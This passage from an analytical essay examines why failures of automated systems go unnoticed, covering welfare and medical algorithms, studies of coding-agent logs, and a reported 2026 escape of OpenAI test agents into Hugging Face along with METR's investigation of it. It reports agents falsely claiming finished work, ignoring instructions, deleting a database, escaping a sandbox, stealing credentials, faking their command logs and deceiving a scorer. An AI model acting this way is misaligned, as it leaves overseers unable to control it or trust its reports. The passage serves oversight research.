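The appeals gave a very good estimate of the error rate. Open Minds reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, and the later review of computer-made findings upheld about 7%. The two rates were close even though innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so an agency might reasonably expect appeals to exaggerate its error rate. Anyone who had added up the results as they came in would have had reason to stop the system.

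Local reporters noticed before the auditors did. When FOX 17 published *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), it had already been reporting for a year on innocent people whom the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, but the 93% figure became public only in December 2016. In December 2023, the agency was still promising to replace the old technology (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

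### A warning system for sepsis

Unlike a benefit claimant, who can usually recognise a false debt, a hospital patient can't tell that a computer has underestimated their risk. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* (2021) notes that nobody had independently validated the model's performance.

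*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

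At the alert setting the researchers examined, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed the rest. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays, so the model missed about one case in every 20 stays. Ward staff would see these misses one at a time, in patients who might have become just as ill without the software.

The problem with Epic's test of its sepsis model was the standard it used, not the arithmetic. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

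Later studies of the original model reported AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses. A hospital could therefore see good results reported elsewhere while the model performed poorly on its own patients.

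In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently.

| | Original version | Second version |
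|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The researchers set both versions to catch 60% of cases, so both missed the same share, but the original raised more false alarms. Staff can see a false alarm when they examine the patient, so this model had visible failures as well as missed cases, which were silent. The visible failures evidently didn't persuade every hospital to stop using it. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the first independent study.

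Even this comparison may undercount the misses for both versions, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but neither the software nor the doctors suspected it, the patient appeared in the data as a correct negative.

### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined how such models work. They trained their own models the same way as the published ones, so their results concern the method, not any particular hospital's software.

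The training data had a flaw that was obvious in hindsight. The images of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific articles and websites, while the images of patients without it came from a single US hospital. A model could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on images from other hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

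To find out what the models were using, the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most affected the prediction. These often included the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. When the researchers swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the model's estimated odds of disease in the image without COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the predictions.

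Simpler models lost as much performance on new images, though they might have been expected to rely less on shortcuts. The same problem occurred with images from a single region of Spain. Testing at another hospital can't rule out shortcuts, because some work in more than one place. For example, if men are more likely than women to have the disease at both hospitals, a model that recognises a patient's sex will seem to recognise the disease.

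Unlike the other cases, this one is not known to have caused years of harm. DeGrave and colleagues first released their findings in 2020, within months of the models they criticised. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review conducted a year into the pandemic that found a lack of models fit for clinical use. The case does show how a test can hide a failure completely. The models were tested in the usual way, on images set aside from the training data, and the results were excellent because those images had the same flaw as the training images.

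Better data helps, though how much is uncertain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found differences in sharpness and contrast that a model could exploit in a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three and combined them with COVID-negative images from a separate collection. A collection that is sound by itself can still create a shortcut when combined with another. The paper's detectors also check only for the kinds of shortcut that their developers thought of.

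### Conditions that let the harm continue

In each case, the operator or developer lacked an independent answer to compare with the system's. When a Robodebt recipient didn't reply, the department could compare the averaged income with the fortnightly reports the person had made while on benefits, but those were the figures it doubted. The department's main published statistic was that about 80% of its initial letters in late 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. Both sides treated a debt as confirmation that the letter was right, although the department might have calculated that debt by averaging.

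The harm was also spread over many people. Robodebt's $1.73 billion was divided into hundreds of thousands of debts averaging a few thousand dollars, whereas a single mistake of that size in the national accounts would probably have prompted an immediate investigation. A debt of a few thousand dollars can ruin someone and still be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Missed cases of sepsis were similarly scattered across wards and hospitals.

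The errors also looked like ordinary outcomes. Some people on benefits do owe money or commit fraud, and some hospital patients develop sepsis without warning, so no single case looked strange to an official or a doctor. Somebody had to compare many cases to see the problem, and usually nobody had that job. The appeals staff in Australia handled rulings individually, and hospitals could install Epic's model without checking it on their own patients.

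Another problem with the two welfare systems was that their operators gained from the errors. Australian ministers had promised savings from Robodebt, and Michigan fined the people it accused, so both governments had a reason not to look for mistakes.

These conditions concern who sees the results, what they can compare them with and what they stand to lose, and have little to do with how capable the system is. An excellent or a terrible system could meet all of them, which counts against the idea that weakness by itself makes failures easy to notice. In the earlier formula, *d* = *a* × *r*, *r* was high for MiDAS because an investigator who looked at a finding would usually have recognised the mistake. But for the agency, *a* was close to zero until it began its review.

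Simplicity did make it easier to trace the harm to its cause. Two sentences are enough to explain why averaging produces false debts, and anyone can check the explanation by hand. DeGrave and colleagues needed special methods to find out what their neural networks were relying on. The fault in MiDAS was harder to examine than the one in Robodebt only because journalists had to request the records.

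The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, that the welfare department keep track of significant tribunal rulings, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions.

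### Failures that never reach an inquiry

We know about these systems because somebody eventually suspected them, so they are a poor guide to how long faulty automation usually lasts. Suppose there are 100 faulty systems. Staff notice 80 of them within a month and switch them off, 15 run for years before anyone investigates, and nobody ever suspects the other 5. Nearly all the inquiries will concern the 15, so a reader will conclude that bad automation tends to run for years, although most of it lasted less than a month. If staff instead caught only 5 quickly and nobody ever suspected the other 80, the same 15 inquiries would appear and the reader would reach the same conclusion.

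The cases therefore show that people don't always notice an incompetent system's failures, but we can't infer from them how often people do. The cases are probably also skewed towards harms that victims or researchers could detect. The people harmed by Robodebt and MiDAS were angry and had letters, payslips and a right of appeal. A patient whose sepsis the software missed had none of these, and that failure came to light only because researchers with access to the records decided to check. An equally bad system could still be running where the victims can't recognise the harm and no researcher has the data.

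Hindsight creates another bias. The warnings about Robodebt look decisive now because they turned out to be right, but officials also receive complaints about programs that work properly. This does little to excuse the department, whose own test had found that over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the ones staff calculated by hand. It is a better excuse for a hospital that had only the developer's figures and a steady stream of false alarms, which every sepsis model produces.

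## Records of agents in use and investigations of incidents

Coding agents leave fuller records than Robodebt or Epic's sepsis model did. Many of the programs that run them save every request, reply and command, so researchers can see how an agent failed and what its user did about it.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. Most of the logs came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, and covered September 2024 to April 2026. The rest came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts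 checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, such as to keep a change small. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, usually by saying that something was finished when it wasn't. Only 18% involved faulty code. An episode could count in more than one category. A false report of success can hide a failure that would otherwise be visible, but these developers found out anyway, often as soon as they tried the feature.

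Tang and colleagues report that the logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9% of the total. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 6% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The 91% isn't the share of failures that users caught, because an episode enters the data only if somebody objected. The detection rate *d* is therefore 100% by construction, and nobody knows how many failures the same developers missed.

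Agents also seem to do better with failures that produce an error message. When the problem was a malformed command or a wrong file path, which usually produces one, the agent corrected itself in about a fifth of the resolved episodes.

Some failures that people noticed are missing from the logs, because a developer can undo a bad change without typing a complaint. Tang and colleagues cite a finding from *SWE-chat* that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the developers' final versions. Developers presumably rejected some of the rest without saying so, though people also discard good code when they change their minds. In *SWE-chat*, a language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of 50 or more. But a model that judges success from the conversation would probably count a failure nobody mentioned as a success, so that figure can't show how many failures are missing from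 the logs.

The study doesn't compare models. SpecStory's files don't record which model was running, and Claude models produced 95% of the labelled responses in the other collection. Two other comparisons in the study help somewhat, although neither isolates the effect of capability.

Complaints per user message fell from February 2025 to April 2026. The shares of complaints about faulty code and misdiagnosed problems also fell, while the shares about disobeyed instructions and false reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers of AI models may reward correct code more than obedience or honest reporting, because correct code is easier to measure. But the same shift could appear if users had stopped reading the code, because they could often still tell from the conversation that an agent had disobeyed an instruction but might miss a coding mistake.

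The other comparison is between developers who used an agent in their code editor and those who used one from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs. Editor users complained 0.132 times per message and command-line users 0.051 times. Faulty code made up 23% of editor users' complaints and 8% of command-line users'. The command-line agents may have written better code, or their users may have looked at less of it. Damage from command-line agents more often reached beyond the code, for example to a live website.

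### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

If people check agents less carefully as they get used to them, code review records should show it. A proposed change to a shared software project is called a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers over about seven months in 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

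They split each person's reviews in half by time and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. They also split the reviews into tenths. From the first tenth to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

These numbers fit two opposite explanations. Suppose that reviewers request changes if and only if they notice a failure. The share of reviews with such a request is then *f* × *d*. If the agents fail on 20% of pull requests at the start (an invented figure), requests could halve in two simple ways.

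| | *f* | *d* | Requests for changes per 100 | Unnoticed failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 0.20 | 0.56 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Last reviews, if the agents improved | 0.10 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Last reviews, if the reviewers grew careless | 0.20 | 0.28 | 5.6 | 14.4 |

Unnoticed failures fall by half under one explanation and rise by nearly two-thirds under the other, and only an independent check of the code could show which is correct. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

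They still favour carelessness, which they call habituation, partly because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that people with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. The drop in comments is weak evidence of carelessness, because people usually comment when they find a problem, and someone who reads every line of a good pull request may have nothing to write.

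Their stronger argument is that approval rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had already reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. If better models were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But each person's count rises over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Practice may also have made some people better at instructing agents, which would have improved the code they received.

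In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of human ones in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' pull requests more often than human ones, by about 10 percentage points. This rules out a general drop in reviewers' standards, but the agents may have improved.

Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose by 9.1 points for GitHub Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor. Only Copilot's rise is clearly distinguishable from zero. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, the rises for Copilot, Devin and Codex were all between 8 and 10 points, so the change seems to depend more on the reviewer than on the agent. The results are also broken down by product, not by model, so they can't show whether people relax more with a stronger model.

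### How experienced developers check agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly for professional work. The developers restricted in advance what an agent could do, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but the SpecBench results show that code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

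*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports that the developers interviewed rarely watched agents as they ran. Some also treated an agent's plan as a stand-in for its work and spent less time on the code. The paper cites a separate analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from the plans they were supposed to follow. A reviewer who approves a sound plan may therefore not have examined what the agent did.

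Users don't always read plans closely either. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or moved straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later or could reverse it. One said they had got into the habit of pressing Enter because they were asked for confirmation repeatedly.

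Skipping the plan can be sensible. One person spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. It becomes a problem when someone relies on each check to catch what another misses and does none of them properly. Both sets of interviews were small, and 12 of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The participants were mostly experienced and understood the technology, so less experienced users probably check less well.

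### Loud incidents and quiet ones

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make any changes. Lemkin found the records missing, and the agent admitted deleting them when asked. It also said, wrongly, that the data couldn't be recovered. An empty database would be hard for its owner to overlook, but the owner might have believed the claim about recovery and never tried to restore the data.

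Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant describe an accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in under an hour. Spending is also easy to see, because somebody eventually gets the bill, and a company can set an alarm to go off much earlier. Even so, an agent this fast can do a lot of harm before anyone responds, so a failure with a *d* close to 1 can still be expensive.

In September 2026, CNN described a false AI-written intelligence report about a Chinese ship. This mistake is harder to notice because readers need independent information to discover it, as they do with the invented crisis in Wu's record.

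None of these failures obviously required a strong agent. A weak agent with the right permissions could delete a database or write a false report, and the deletion would be easier to notice than the false report whether the agent was weak or strong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in involved very capable agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws, when some of the agents got out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to notice beforehand.

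| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents continued to exchange messages |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the scan to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal server, and staff found that an intruder had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaw and resumed its security tests on 7 July |
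| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compared evidence and found that it matched |

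The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed within days. OpenAI took until 20 July to realise that its own agents were responsible. Its investigation started with an alert triggered by activity inside its own network that hadn't contributed to the break-in.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The agents scanned a network, crashed a server and left stolen credentials where investigators could find them. OpenAI's staff saw much of this but didn't recognise what it meant. In the earlier formula, *d* = *a* × *r*, attention (*a*) was reasonably high and recognition (*r*) was low.

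A network scan could also easily have looked like part of the job, because staff expect agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but the test ran without them. If that is right, OpenAI could have caught the same agents much more easily with a checker it already had.

Other activity took longer to discover. In late September, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. That day OpenAI disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but wouldn't say when. By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data (*OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*,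 Free Press Journal, 2026). Two weeks later it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed those two until months after they happened.

This is good evidence that strong agents' misconduct can go unnoticed for months. It is much weaker evidence that this happens more with strong agents than with weak ones, because OpenAI found these incidents through an enormous search that it began only after a public break-in. Few companies would search a weak agent's logs so thoroughly.

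### What it took to explain the agents' behaviour

Matching the credentials established which company's agents were responsible, but it took a second investigation to explain why they had acted as they did. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

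The investigators first had to check whether they had the right records. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample could easily miss agents that had used the message board but stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, whatever they had done there. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

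The fuller records corrected at least one mistake. "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as METR had thought. The name usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

The agents had experimented with faking the record of their own commands, and METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot. METR thinks larger successful tampering is unlikely, because it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts, but it can't rule this out.

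The agents' reasoning revealed a motive that their actions alone would not have shown. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had found a way to produce the expected answers but believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained properly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks.

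Moving the answers somewhere safer would help against agents that want to steal them, but not against agents trying to fool the scorer. The agents went to great lengths to deceive the scorer because they were worried about a check that, as far as METR knows, it never carried out. They left plenty of evidence for the people who investigated.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts missed data and invented differences between datasets. METR also worried that they described the attackers too charitably or exaggerated how well the attackers had coordinated. It had no specific evidence that an analyst had lied but wasn't confident it would have noticed if one had.

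METR couldn't run the main model again because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of motive, which is to change one condition and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while negotiating the wording, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

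The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a fuller inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. According to OpenAI's report, the main model had trained during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so it may have learned then that both were useful. Confirming this would require comparing the model with one trained under different conditions.

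### Telling incompetence from intent

Most failures will never get an investigation like METR's, so people usually explain them by what they already think of the agent. If it often makes mistakes, they reasonably assume it has made another, so they will tend to classify a weak agent's rare deliberate acts as errors.

In an invented example, a weak agent and a strong agent each deliberately delete one file in 10,000 tasks, knowing that they shouldn't. The weak agent also deletes 50 files by accident, and the strong agent deletes one by accident. An investigator looking into one of these deletions finds that the agent reread the rule against deleting files just before it acted, which we assume is 20 times as likely if the deletion was deliberate.

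| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletions per 10,000 tasks | 50 | 1 |
| Deliberate deletions per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a given deletion was deliberate | 2% | 50% |
| Chance after the investigator's discovery | 29% | 95% |

The same evidence makes intent very likely for the strong agent and still unlikely for the weak one, and both judgments are sound. But an investigator with limited time will probably never examine the weak agent's deletions closely enough to find that any was deliberate, and will record all 51 as accidents. The agent then keeps its reputation for making mistakes, so the next deliberate deletion will look like an accident too.

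Ordinary logs also make it hard to tell whether an agent failed by mistake or by choice. Tang and colleagues attribute 36% of their episodes to the agent not following a clear instruction, but this category includes both agents that lost track of the instruction and agents that chose to ignore it. In another 27%, the log didn't show the cause. That share was 48% for false reports about the agent's own work, where honesty matters most. Two human experts who labelled a sample gave the same causes only 65% of the time.

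People can also make the reverse error and see intent where there was only a mistake. This is more likely with capable agents, because people tend to assume that a competent system meant to produce the result it got. An agent's own account can encourage the same error. The Replit agent told Lemkin that it had panicked, but a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it reflects what happened. Reasoning that an agent wrote before acting is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, though it can also be incomplete.

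One episode in METR's investigation shows that an incident can be misinterpreted even when the reasoning is available. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that the proposal was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

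A single act can also be both deliberate and mistaken. The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they didn't join by accident. But they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them, and their tasks were impossible because of someone else's error. Neither incompetence nor intent alone would fully explain the incident.

If a company treats an agent's deliberate act as a mistake, it may fix one faulty command and leave the agent's willingness to break rules unchanged. It may also retrain or withdraw an agent over an honest mistake without fixing the confusing instruction that caused it, which could then mislead the next agent. Restricting what an agent can delete or spend helps in either case, and a company can do it before it knows the cause.

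If an agent breaks a rule the same way every time, that is some evidence that it has an aim, but it could also have a persistent misunderstanding, since both produce consistent behaviour. The evidence for an aim is stronger if the agent breaks the rule only when it believes nobody is checking, because a misunderstanding wouldn't usually depend on that.

### Why incidents don't give a detection rate

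Incident records, like the inquiries into Robodebt and MiDAS, leave out the failures that nobody noticed. They also leave out those that nobody made public. If *n* is the number of tasks an agent performs and *p* is the share of noticed failures that become public, then

recorded incidents = *n* × *f* × *d* × *p*.

Incident records usually show only how many failures became public, not how many occurred or what share people noticed. Suppose a weak agent fails 10,000 times, people notice 80% of the failures, and one in 800 of the noticed failures becomes public. A strong agent fails 500 times, people notice 40%, and one in 20 of those becomes public. Each agent then has ten recorded incidents, although people are twice as likely to notice the weak agent's failures. The share of noticed failures that becomes public could plausibly differ between agents, because a break-in by an unreleased research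 model is more newsworthy than a small model's wrong invoice.

Published accounts often don't name the model, so readers can't look up how capable it was. Even with the name, they can't tell how difficult the task was for it. The Hugging Face case is unusually well documented, but the model that did most of the work was unreleased, so outsiders can't test it.

Comparing how long incidents lasted also makes the failures of newer agents, which are usually the stronger ones, seem to be found sooner than they really are. If a model started work in May 2026, no failure found by December can have gone unnoticed for years, and the failures that take longest to notice haven't been found yet.
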